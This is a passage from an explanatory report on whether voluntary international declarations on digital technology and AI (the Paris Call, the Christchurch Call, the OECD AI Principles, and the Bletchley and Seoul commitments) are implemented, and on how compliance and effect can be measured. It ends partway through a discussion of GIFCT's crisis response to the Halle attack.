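# Whether voluntary international declarations on digital technology are carried out: the Christchurch Call, the Paris Call, the OECD AI Principles and the Bletchley and Seoul commitments

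## What are these declarations, and what did each ask for?

Since 2018 governments and technology companies have signed a series of international declarations on digital technology, written commitments that they do not intend to be legally binding. The main ones are the Paris Call on cybersecurity (2018), the Christchurch Call on terrorist content online (2019), the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, or OECD (2019), the Bletchley Declaration on the safety of advanced AI (2023) and a group of documents from the AI summit in Seoul (2024). Dozens of states signed most of them, but no court can enforce them. Some signatories do what they promised anyway, though it is hard to tell how much signing influenced them. Any answer depends on what exactly they promised, which differs a good deal between the texts.

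### Why governments choose texts that do not bind them

A treaty creates obligations under international law. A state that breaks one is legally responsible for the breach, and the states it injures may claim reparation. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) defines a non-binding agreement as one that does not trigger the international rules on compliance and responsibility for breach.

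The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that drafts and clarifies international law, has been working on its own definition of non-binding agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the latest version as chair of the drafting committee. It covers written agreements among states and international organisations, and its main condition is that the agreement "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The committee included "as such" because a non-binding text can still have indirect legal consequences, for instance as evidence of how states understand a treaty. It also excluded private entities from the project. The promises that companies made in Seoul therefore fall outside the definition, and a company's signature on the Paris or Christchurch Call is a different kind of act from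 a government's.

Domestic politics explains much of the appeal of non-binding agreements. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, but the executive branch maintains that it can make a non-binding agreement on almost any topic without asking Congress. Bradley and colleagues report that the Clinton administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, the George W. Bush administration about 12 and the Obama administration about five. When a congressional committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the nuclear agreement with Iran was not a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Bradley and colleagues also collected more than three thousand non-binding US agreements. In their survey of experts and officials in more than a dozen other countries, they found a similar shift in many of those countries.

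They also cite secrecy as a motive, because until September 2023 American officials had no general duty to report non-binding agreements to Congress or to publish them. Secrecy has little bearing on the declarations compared here, which governments announced at summits and wanted people to notice. Speed is more relevant, because ministers can settle a text in the weeks before a meeting, skip ratification and revise it later just as easily. Declarations are also open to social media platforms and AI developers, which cannot become parties to a treaty. This matters a lot for terrorist content and AI, since private firms run the platforms and build the models.

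Governments give up some advantages of a treaty when they choose a non-binding declaration. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, a set of slides for the Council of Europe, lists reasons why negotiators may still want a treaty. One is that a breach can damage a state's reputation and bring reciprocal penalties even where direct legal enforcement is unlikely. Another is that a treaty may let them use domestic courts. In the joint article, Bradley and colleagues stress how much the two forms have in common. International law often relies on coordination, reciprocity and reputation for its enforcement, and those pressures can work on a non-binding promise too. The two positions are compatible because reputation is at stake in both cases, but it is unclear how much weaker its effect is when the promise has no legal force.

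### Obligation, precision and delegation

All of these declarations are non-binding, so classifying them as binding or non-binding does not distinguish one from another. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) allows finer distinctions. It describes any international commitment along three dimensions, each of which is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

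*Obligation* is the extent to which a commitment legally binds an actor, so that others may judge its behaviour by the rules and procedures of international law. It ranges from unconditional duties, through duties with escape clauses and recommendations, to an explicit statement that no one intends to be bound. A state cannot bring a legal claim against another under a non-binding text, but it can argue that the other should have kept its word and apply political pressure.

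*Precision* is the extent to which rules "unambiguously define the conduct they require, authorize, or proscribe". A rule against driving faster than 50 miles per hour is more precise than a rule against driving recklessly, which leaves someone to judge later what counts as reckless. The least precise provisions are so loose that nobody can determine whether conduct complies. Vagueness is a bigger problem between states than within them. A national court can give "recklessly" a settled meaning over the years, but few international bodies have that power, so the states that made a vague promise usually interpret it themselves. A precise rule need not be demanding, since a limit of 55 miles per hour requires no change from people who already drive at 50.

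*Delegation* is the extent to which signatories authorize third parties to carry out the rules, interpret them, settle disputes about them and, in some cases, add new ones. The highest level is an international court with binding powers. Declarations fall much lower, in the range that covers monitoring, publicity and simple forums for negotiation. A secretariat, the staff who run a declaration between summits, is a modest form of delegation.

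Obligation, precision and delegation can vary independently. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was explicitly non-binding and delegated little authority, yet it was moderately precise. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definitions. Including it would have made the concept of legalization useless for studying whether legalization leads to compliance.

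### The Paris Call (November 2018)

French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace on 12 November 2018. According to the Council of Europe, it had the support of more than 50 states, 90 non-governmental and academic organisations, and 130 companies and business groups. The United States, Russia and China, three of the leading powers in cyberspace, did not join at the launch.

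The supporters agreed on nine principles. They would work together to:

1. prevent and recover from cyberattacks that threaten people and critical infrastructure;
2. protect the "public core" of the internet;
3. resist foreign interference in elections through hacking;
4. prevent the theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property;
5. stop malicious software and techniques from spreading;
6. make digital products more secure over their whole life;
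7. improve everyday security habits, or "cyber hygiene";
8. stop private actors from hacking back;
9. promote international norms of responsible behaviour.

The supporters introduce all of this with the phrase "affirm our willingness to work together", which commits them to about as little as a signatory can. The wording is also imprecise. The supporters did not define the public core of the internet or cyber hygiene, and they did not distinguish between what a government should do and what a company should do.

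The most concrete item concerns hacking back, in which the victim of a cyberattack breaks into the attacker's systems. Supporters agreed to "take steps to prevent non-State actors, including the private sector, from hacking-back". An outsider could check whether a government has a law against hacking back, but many states already prohibited unauthorised access to computers, and "take steps" sets no minimum. The supporters also recognised the Budapest Convention, a binding treaty on cybercrime, as "a key tool", but did not promise to join it.

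The Paris Call's supporters created no secretariat and asked nobody for reports. They agreed to meet again in 2019, at the Paris Peace Forum and at the Internet Governance Forum in Berlin. Those two meetings are the only dated commitments in the Call.

### The Christchurch Call (May 2019)

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 members of the Muslim community of Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Two months later, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and President Macron brought political leaders and technology companies to Paris to adopt a joint text, the Christchurch Call (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Christchurch Call to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online adopted*). *Christchurch Call to eliminate terrorist & violent extremist content online* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2019) lists 17 governments, the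 European Commission and eight companies as supporters. The companies were Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube, which Google owns (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Eight companies, 17 govts support Christchurch Call*). The United States endorsed the Call's overall goals but declined to sign, citing its constitutional protection of free speech. It joined in 2021.

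*The Christchurch Call to Action* covers terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC), a category that the signatories did not define. It contains 25 commitments, of which governments made five, online service providers made seven, and the two groups made 13 together.

The five government commitments are the loosest. Governments promised to counter the drivers of extremism through education and the fight against inequality, to encourage ethical standards in the media, to support industry standards for reporting on attacks, and to "consider appropriate action" against the spread of terrorist and violent extremist content, which could include new regulation. A government that considered a law and then decided against it would have kept that last promise. Only the fifth commitment, to "ensure effective enforcement of applicable laws" against such content, requires a result, and it doesn't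 require new laws.

Companies accepted firmer language, including a promise to "implement regular and transparent public reporting" on the quantity and nature of the TVEC they detect and remove, in a measurable form and with a clear methodology. This is the easiest promise in the Call to check, because anyone can look for such a report and see whether it explains how the company counted. Companies also undertook to "implement immediate, effective measures" against the risk that TVEC spreads through livestreaming, a direct response to the livestreaming of the Christchurch attack. They also promised to offer appeals to users whose posts they remove, review the algorithms that may steer people towards extremist material, and invest in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). This industry body maintains a shared database of hashes, digital fingerprints that let one platform recognise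 a file that another has already identified.

The most practical of the thirteen joint commitments is to develop processes for responding quickly and together when TVEC spreads after an attack. Governments and companies added that this "may require the development of a shared crisis protocol". Much of the rest is support for research, civil society and smaller platforms, and three commitments do little more than affirm, acknowledge or promise further initiatives.

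Overall, the Christchurch Call is more precise than the Paris Call, mainly in its section on companies, but it delegates no more authority. The signatories set no deadline for any of the 25 commitments, named no secretariat and assigned nobody to check compliance. The closest they came to such arrangements was a pledge to support "practical, non-duplicative initiatives" to ensure the commitments were delivered.

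### The OECD AI Principles (May 2019)

On 22 May 2019, one week after the Paris meeting, ministers of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Forty-two governments adhered at the outset: the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. By December 2023 there were 46, according to an OECD (2024) report to its governing Council. China, India and Russia have not adhered, but all three belong to the G20, whose leaders in June 2019 welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

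The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a type of text that the organisation describes as "not legally binding". The OECD regards its Recommendations as political commitments and expects adherents to "do their best to implement them". It also has a binding instrument, the Decision, but its members chose a Recommendation.

The Recommendation sets out five principles for everyone who develops, deploys or operates AI. Their original headings were inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Its five recommendations for governments are to invest in AI research, foster a digital ecosystem for AI, shape an enabling policy environment, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally. Companies did not sign, although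 the Council called on them to follow the principles.

The OECD AI Principles define "AI system" and "AI actors" in detail, and the Council has since revised the definition of an AI system to cover generative models. The recommendations to governments are looser, relying on "should", "consider" and "as appropriate". Governments "should consider long-term public investment" in research, for example, but the text gives no amount or date. The easiest recommendations to check are that governments should "review and adapt, as appropriate, their policy and regulatory frameworks" and should encourage and use internationally comparable indicators of AI research and deployment. A strategy document or a new law would be evidence of the first, but so could almost any activity in AI policy.

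The OECD Principles go further than any other declaration in this group in delegating follow-up work. A standing committee of member governments, now called the Digital Policy Committee, was told to monitor implementation and report to the Council "no later than five years following its adoption", that is, by May 2024. It also had to write practical guidance and run a forum where governments exchange experience. The OECD's permanent staff support the committee. Its monitoring is not an independent evaluation, since the committee consists of the governments whose conduct it reports on.

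### The Bletchley Declaration (November 2023)

The British government convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the opening day, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed to a declaration. Unlike the earlier declarations, this one included both China and the United States. Russia was absent, and companies attended the summit but did not sign the declaration.

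The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The signatories recognised that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and for each country to develop risk-based policies, with testing tools, evaluation metrics and "relevant public sector capability". The declaration does not use the term "AI safety institutes" for public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks; "relevant public sector capability" is the closest it comes.

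The drafting makes clear that the declarations are not legally binding, although the signatories never called their promises voluntary or non-binding. The wording matters because, as Abbott and colleagues note, a significant agreement between states is assumed to be binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. Governments "resolve", "encourage" and "look forward", and they promise cooperation to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". According to the US State Department's manual on the subject, undertakings this general, with no criteria for performance, frequently reflect an intent not to be legally bound.

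Two commitments are specific enough to check. The governments resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", and they looked forward to "meeting again in 2024". They set no date, budget or membership for the network. They also created no secretariat, so follow-up fell to whichever government hosted the next summit.

### The Seoul documents (May 2024)

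South Korea and Britain hosted that summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three government texts and one set of company promises, which are easy to confuse because news coverage tends to call them all "the Seoul commitments".

The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety science. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts and the ministers' statement of the following day. In the Declaration, the leaders supported one another's efforts "to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions". No government promised to found an institute, and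 a research programme would also fit the wording. In the annex, the leaders stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and said they intended to coordinate their work and report progress, but did not specify to whom or when they would report.

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union then agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The group no longer included Brazil, China and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, but it added Mexico and New Zealand. The law firm Freshfields said in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that the signatories to most of the Seoul texts were generally Western-allied democracies.

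The Ministerial Statement contains the most checkable promise that governments made at either summit. Ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model would be severe unless someone reduced them, such as the ability to help a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight. Their target date was the next summit, which France would host in February 2025. However, the ministers only expressed "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". The UK government's press release on the statement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, describes a much stronger commitment, with countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds".

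The fourth document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, is the only one in the group that companies alone signed. Sixteen signed at the launch: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu was the only one from mainland China, whose government signed none of the Seoul texts. More organisations joined later, according to the update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

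AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) archives the full text of the commitments, in which each company agreed to write its own safety framework and publish it by the French summit. A safety framework is a policy on how the company measures severe risks from its most advanced models and what it does about them. It had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company had arrived at them, and describe what would happen if a model reached one. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

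On paper, the Seoul commitments are the most precise of all the declarations, because they name a product (a framework from each company), a date and a condition for stopping. But much of that precision depends on the signatory, since each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons, and may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase risk. There is almost no delegation. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, but the text does not assign them or anyone else to check the frameworks. Each company is to report publicly on itself and share further detail with "trusted actors".

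The table sets the texts next to one another as they stood at launch. A deadline appears only where the signatories wrote one down.

| Declaration | Addressee | Signatories at launch | Most checkable promises | Deadline | Body in charge of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, November 2018 | Governments, companies and civil society, without distinction | More than 50 states, 90 NGOs and academic bodies, 130 companies and groups | Take steps against hacking back; meet again | 2019 for two meetings; none for the nine principles | None |
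| Christchurch Call, May 2019 | Governments (5 commitments), online services (7), both together (13) | 17 governments, the European Commission, 8 companies | Companies: regular public reports on TVEC, measures on livestreaming. Jointly: processes for rapid response after an attack | None, apart from the word "immediate" for livestreaming | None |
| OECD AI Principles, May 2019 | Governments; the five principles also address companies and other AI actors | 42 governments | Review policy and regulatory frameworks; use comparable indicators | None for governments; May 2024 for the report to the Council | OECD Digital Policy Committee |
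| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Governments | 28 countries and the EU | Support a research network; meet again | 2024 for the next meeting | None |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, May 2024 | Governments | 10 countries and the EU | Support efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes or similar bodies; develop an international network | None | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Governments | 27 countries and the EU | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk | French summit, February 2025 | None |
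| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Companies | 16 companies | Publish a safety framework with thresholds; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above them | French summit, February 2025, for the framework | None; each company reports on itself |

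## How can follow-through on a voluntary pledge be measured?

Checking whether a signatory kept a promise requires different evidence from checking whether the promise made any difference. A precise text with a deadline, such as the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, makes it easier to see whether signatories kept their word, but it does not show whether they would have done the same without signing.

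### Compliance, implementation and effect

*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) defines compliance as conduct that conforms to a rule, whatever the reason. Implementation means putting a commitment into practice, for instance by passing a law or creating an office. Effectiveness is the desired change in behaviour that the rule causes.

Compliance with an agreement often doesn't mean that the agreement changed behavior. Raustiala notes that, for most of their history, the international whaling treaties set quotas at roughly the level the industry wanted to catch anyway. Compliance looked nearly perfect, although the quotas changed almost nothing. Similarly, a state whose law already covered the Paris Call's principle on hacking back could claim to comply on the day it signed, without changing anything.

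A signatory's compliance can also remain in doubt after it has taken real steps to implement a promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve AI companies published after the Seoul summit and found many of the commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. Writing a framework counts as implementation, but it doesn't show that a company would hold back a model whose risks were too high.

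A rule can have an effect even if not everyone follows it. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, for example, but Raustiala argues that they still drive more slowly than they would without one. The Seoul promise could have worked in a similar way. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty companies that had signed by then had not published a framework, so the compliance rate was 60%. That rate doesn't show how much effect the promise had. If several of the other twelve companies wrote their frameworks only because they had signed, the effect was substantial, but if all twelve would have published one anyway, there was none.

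### Why high compliance may mean little

Governments and companies choose which declarations to sign, and often help to write them. They tend to sign what they already planned to do, so their later good conduct may result from those plans rather than from signing. This selection problem affects almost any attempt to credit a declaration with results.

In the early 1990s a group of scholars argued that states generally comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous texts, a lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and so thought help and discussion would work better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed what it showed. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the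 local orchestras. She counts the wrong notes in their concerts, finds very few and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments avoid spending years negotiating promises they expect to break.

The board member needs a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose *depth*, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe depth directly, so they suggest estimating it from the situation at the time of signing or from the trend in the years before, and admit that both estimates are crude. By this standard, some celebrated agreements look shallow. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals that people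 credit to the Montreal Protocol came before states had ratified it.

Depth matters because deeper promises create a stronger temptation to cheat. Downs and colleagues model two countries that each start with a 100% tariff. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. If the model is right, declarations without penalties should contain mostly shallow promises, or signatories should often break the deep ones.

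Downs and colleagues acknowledge that the argument applies only where each party would gain by defecting while the others cooperate. Where the parties mainly need to coordinate, a deep promise may need little enforcement. This is probably true of some digital promises, such as the Christchurch Call's plan for a joint response after an attack, since a platform gains little by staying out. A promise to withhold an unsafe AI model is different, because a competitor may release one.

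Researchers can score a pledge's depth, or ambition, separately from compliance, because a compliance score alone doesn't distinguish keeping an easy promise from keeping a hard one. Juricevic (2000), in *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, rated the ambition of each summit promise on a five-point scale and asked, among other things, whether it maintained or changed the status quo. A promise to "continue to" do something counted as maintaining it.

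### Does signing change anything?

The closest thing to a direct test comes from monetary policy. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accept Article VIII of its treaty promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein reanalysed the same data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997.

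She compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. If sick people take it and healthy people don't, comparing the two groups reveals little about the drug's effect. Among countries that eventually signed Article VIII, the share with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31% about four years *before* they signed. IMF staff encouraged this sequence by urging members to sign once they had removed most of their restrictions. On this account, signing separates the countries that were already going to comply from the rest.

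Von Stein then built a statistical model that accounted for unmeasured motives, such as a government's commitment to open markets. The estimated effect of signing fell to 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and to almost nothing after that. She attributed between 31% and 95% of the earlier estimate to selection.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Only governments that expect to comply will take on the political burden of ratification. Having staked their reputation, they try harder than others to keep their word when circumstances become unfavourable. Simmons and Hopkins also argued that good behaviour before signature may be an effect of the treaty, if governments change their policies so that they can sign.

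Their reply traced most of the gap between the two estimates to other modelling choices, such as how to account for the passage of time, and showed that von Stein's estimator was statistically unreliable. For their own estimate, they matched signatories with non-signatories that had the same recent record of restrictions and similar economies. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, signatories were about 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to impose restrictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points. Matching accounts only for measured differences, so an unmeasured difference in political will could still explain part of the result.

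Both sides therefore found some effect, at least at first, and neither trusts a simple comparison of signatories with non-signatories. Their findings apply only partly to declarations. A minister can endorse a declaration without a vote in parliament, so a signature is weaker evidence of a government's intentions than ratification is. It also puts less of the government's reputation at stake. Screening and constraint should therefore both be weaker for declarations than for treaties.

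### The main tools and their biases

The simplest tool is a **self-report**. Signatories know more about their own conduct than anyone else, but they decide what to include and they want to look good. In an extreme case that Raustiala describes, the Soviet Union systematically falsified its data on whale catches to appear to be within its quota. Signatories are less likely to invent evidence when it is a law that anyone can look up. More often, they probably present old policies as follow-through and leave out failures.

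**Counts of policies in a database**, such as the OECD's collection of national AI policies, cover many countries at low cost. But a statute and a leaflet may each count as one entry, and governments with more staff to submit entries look more active. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve on this by scoring each jurisdiction's whole set of official AI policies and tying every score to a specific provision. It explicitly assesses what governments have put on paper, not enforcement or results.

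The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has assessed promises from the summits of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, every year since 1996. It **scores each member from −1 to +1**. Under the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. To turn an average into a percentage, coders add one, divide by two and multiply by 100. A score of 50% can therefore mean that every member partly complied, or that half complied fully and the other half failed.

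Two of the rules push scores in opposite directions. Coders give −1 if they search thoroughly and find no evidence, which penalises governments that publish little. They give +1 if a member had already met a simple yes-or-no promise before the summit, such as ratifying a treaty, and does not reverse course, because the manual treats not retreating as a form of compliance. That is reasonable for measuring compliance, but a high score may reflect no new action. Coders do not have to show that the summit caused a member's action, although evidence of a causal link gives the action more weight.

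**Rubric scoring of public documents** breaks a promise into smaller questions. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to American pledges from 2023 that resemble the Seoul commitments. It turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, but it was 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and eleven companies scored zero there. A zero may reflect poor security or a company's decision to keep its security arrangements confidential. Wang and colleagues point out that companies control their own scores by deciding what to disclose.

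These scores are also an unreliable measure of the pledge's effect because a company could earn points for things it did before it signed. Wang and colleagues supplemented their manual search with an automated one that covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, but the first companies signed that July and Apple signed a year later. Early signatories also tended to score higher, as one would expect if the keenest companies signed first.

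**Interviews** can reveal why a government or company acted, which documents often omit. They are also the easiest evidence to slant. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice-president of public policy, described the White House commitments as a foundation for much of the work with policymakers and governments, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Amazon had signed those commitments and may well prefer them to binding rules. Testimony from officials who negotiated a declaration needs similar caution and is more convincing when it matches a document from the time.

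### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, ten governments sign a declaration promising to adopt a national policy on AI safety. Six already have one, two adopt one afterwards and two never do. Of ten similar governments that do not sign, six also have a policy at the start, and one more adopts one in the same period.

| Group | Had the policy before | Adopted it afterwards | Never adopted it |
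|---|---|---|---|
| 10 signatories | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 similar non-signatories | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Eight of the ten signatories have the policy, so compliance is 80%. Under the G7 Research Group's method, eight scores of +1 and two of −1 average +0.6, which also converts to 80%. But only two governments did anything after signing, so at most 20 of the 80 percentage points are new. One in ten of the non-signatories also adopted the policy, which suggests that about 10 of those 20 points would have come about anyway, leaving 10 points, or one government.

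The result depends on which group "one in ten" refers to. In the table, it refers to all non-signatories. If instead one in ten of the non-signatories without a policy had adopted one, the same rate would give 0.4 adoptions among the four signatories without a policy. That would leave 1.6 of the two adoptions, or 16 points.

Either figure rests on several assumptions:

- Without the declaration, signatories would have adopted the policy at the same rate as non-signatories. If they were keener from the start, the estimate is too high.
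- The declaration did not influence non-signatories. If the one that adopted the policy copied it from the declaration, the estimate is too low.
- None of the six early adopters acted in order to be able to sign, and none kept its policy only because it had signed. Otherwise the declaration had effects that the subtraction misses.
- The researcher looked equally hard for policies in both groups and applied the same definition.

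Even if all of these hold, the groups are so small that a single government's decision changes the result by 10 points. The whole difference could therefore be due to chance.

### Four tests for crediting a declaration

Few real declarations come with ten well-matched non-signatories. It is still possible to ask four questions about any act that someone credits to a declaration:

1. *Was the act new?* A new law, budget or office may be an effect of the declaration. A signatory that renames an existing programme, or announces the same money twice, has at most complied.
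2. *Did it come after signature?* The date when work began matters more than the date of the announcement, since a law that passes six months after a summit was probably in draft before it. An earlier act can still count if there is evidence that the signatory took it in order to sign, as Simmons and Hopkins suggest may happen.
3. *Did officials cite the declaration?* For a company, the equivalent is a reference in its own policy. A mention in the papers behind a decision is better evidence than a speech at the next summit. Citations are cheap, though, and people can add them to decisions they have already made.
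4. *Did non-signatories do the same?* If they acted at a similar rate, a shared cause such as a terrorist attack or a new technology is a more likely explanation. The comparison is hard to make for the Bletchley Declaration, because both the United States and China signed it and few countries with comparable AI industries remained outside. For company promises, the comparison should be with firms of similar size and resources that did not sign.

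## What did governments and platforms do after the Christchurch Call?

Companies and governments did more together after the Christchurch Call than its loose wording required. They set up protocols for responding to livestreamed attacks, and the largest platforms turned an industry forum into an organisation with its own staff. Actions that governments took at home because they had signed are much harder to find. When civil society groups tried to report on ten signatories individually, some of the governments and companies objected, and the groups voted to keep those reports private.

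### GIFCT and the crisis protocols

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT, the industry's forum on terrorist content, in 2017, two years before the Call. At a Christchurch Call event in September 2019, Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg, who then chaired GIFCT, presented a plan to relaunch it as an independent body. According to the New Zealand foreign ministry's *Significant progress under Christchurch Call announced at UN Leaders’ Week*, the companies promised a fully staffed legal entity that would cover violent extremism as well as terrorism. At the same event, New Zealand and France welcomed 32 new countries and international organisations as supporters of the Call.

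GIFCT became a non-governmental organisation with its own technology and counterterrorism teams, but its founders kept control of the board. *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a study by the British communications regulator Ofcom, cites a human rights assessment by the consultancy BSR, which called a board of four founding companies unsustainable in the longer run. BSR advised GIFCT to consider sharing decisions with other stakeholders within two years. GIFCT's annual review, *2025* (2025), presents a recent expansion of the board as a response to that advice. The two new members for 2026, Discord and Twitch, are also technology companies. Governments and civil society have seats on a separate committee that only advises.

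GIFCT's membership has grown faster, from 19 companies in September 2022 to nearly 40 by the end of 2025. The new members included TikTok, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic.

The Call's signatories had also promised to develop processes for a rapid joint response after an attack. MFAT's *Christchurch Call* lists three protocols that did not exist at the time of the Christchurch attack:

- The Christchurch Call's own protocol connects governments, companies and civil society. According to Ofcom, it was the first to set out what counts as a crisis and what each sector should do in one.
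- Any EU member state or Europol, the EU's police agency, can activate the European Union's protocol. By October 2022 they had used it once, after a terrorist murdered the French teacher Samuel Paty.
- GIFCT's Content Incident Protocol covers its member companies.

GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* gives four conditions for activating the industry protocol. There must be a real terrorist or mass violence event; the attacker or an accomplice must have streamed or recorded it; the footage must show murder or attempted murder; and the footage must be spreading on member platforms, or so widely elsewhere that it will inevitably reach them. If GIFCT's board decides the conditions are met, staff alert all members and the affected government, and members start sharing digital fingerprints of the footage.

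GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* records nine activations of this protocol between October 2019 and May 2025, and two of a lower level for photographs, audio and text. In September 2025 GIFCT replaced both with a single category, the "Perpetrator Content Incident", which it had activated 11 times by the end of October 2026. One of these activations followed an attack in Schongau, Germany, in July 2026, after which members again shared fingerprints of the attacker's footage, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026). GIFCT activated the new category as many times in about a year as it had activated the two old ones in six. The increase may be partly due to more attacks of this kind, but the criteria also changed, and a larger membership will notice more footage.

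### How a fingerprint match works

The fingerprints, or hashes, are the main technical tool in all this. A match takes five steps:

1. A member company finds a video or image of the attack on its service and judges that it breaks the company's rules.
2. Software converts the file into a hash, a short string of characters calculated from what the images look like. Two copies that look almost the same produce the same hash or very similar ones, even if someone has compressed one of them.
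3. The company adds the hash to GIFCT's database with a label for the attack. It does not share the video or any data about the user who posted it, and other members cannot easily rebuild the video from the hash.
4. A second company calculates hashes for the files on its own service, including new uploads, and compares them with the database.
5. If two hashes are close enough, the second company's system flags the file. That company then blocks it, removes it or sends it to a moderator, according to its own rules.

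GIFCT's hash database cannot stop an attacker's original live broadcast, because a video can be matched only after someone has found and hashed it. People who want to spread such footage crop it or add borders, since heavy editing prevents the software from matching the file until the new version is hashed. If a company mistakenly hashes a legitimate news clip, it may cause several others to remove the clip. Companies outside GIFCT have no access to the database.

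### The attacks in Halle and Buffalo

The Christchurch attack is the baseline for judging these tools. The gunman's broadcast ran for 17 minutes on Facebook and drew about 4,000 views before the company removed it. Over the next 24 hours Facebook removed 1.5 million copies, more than 1.2 million of them at upload, so roughly 300,000 got onto the site before they were removed.

On 9 October 2019 a gunman failed to break into a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and killed two people nearby. He broadcast the attack for 35 minutes on Twitch, Amazon's streaming site. According to Fortune (2019), about five people watched live, and more than 2,000 saw the recording in the roughly 30 minutes before Twitch removed it.

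The Halle attack led to the first live use of the Content Incident Protocol, and GIFCT (2019) published a timeline of the response. GIFCT's founding members first contacted one another at about 5:00 a.m. Pacific time. They learned of the video at about 9:15 and declared an incident at 10:09, after Twitch had removed the recording. The members hashed 36 visually distinct videos, compared with about 800 after Christchurch, and GIFCT concluded that the Halle footage had been "significantly less impactful online".

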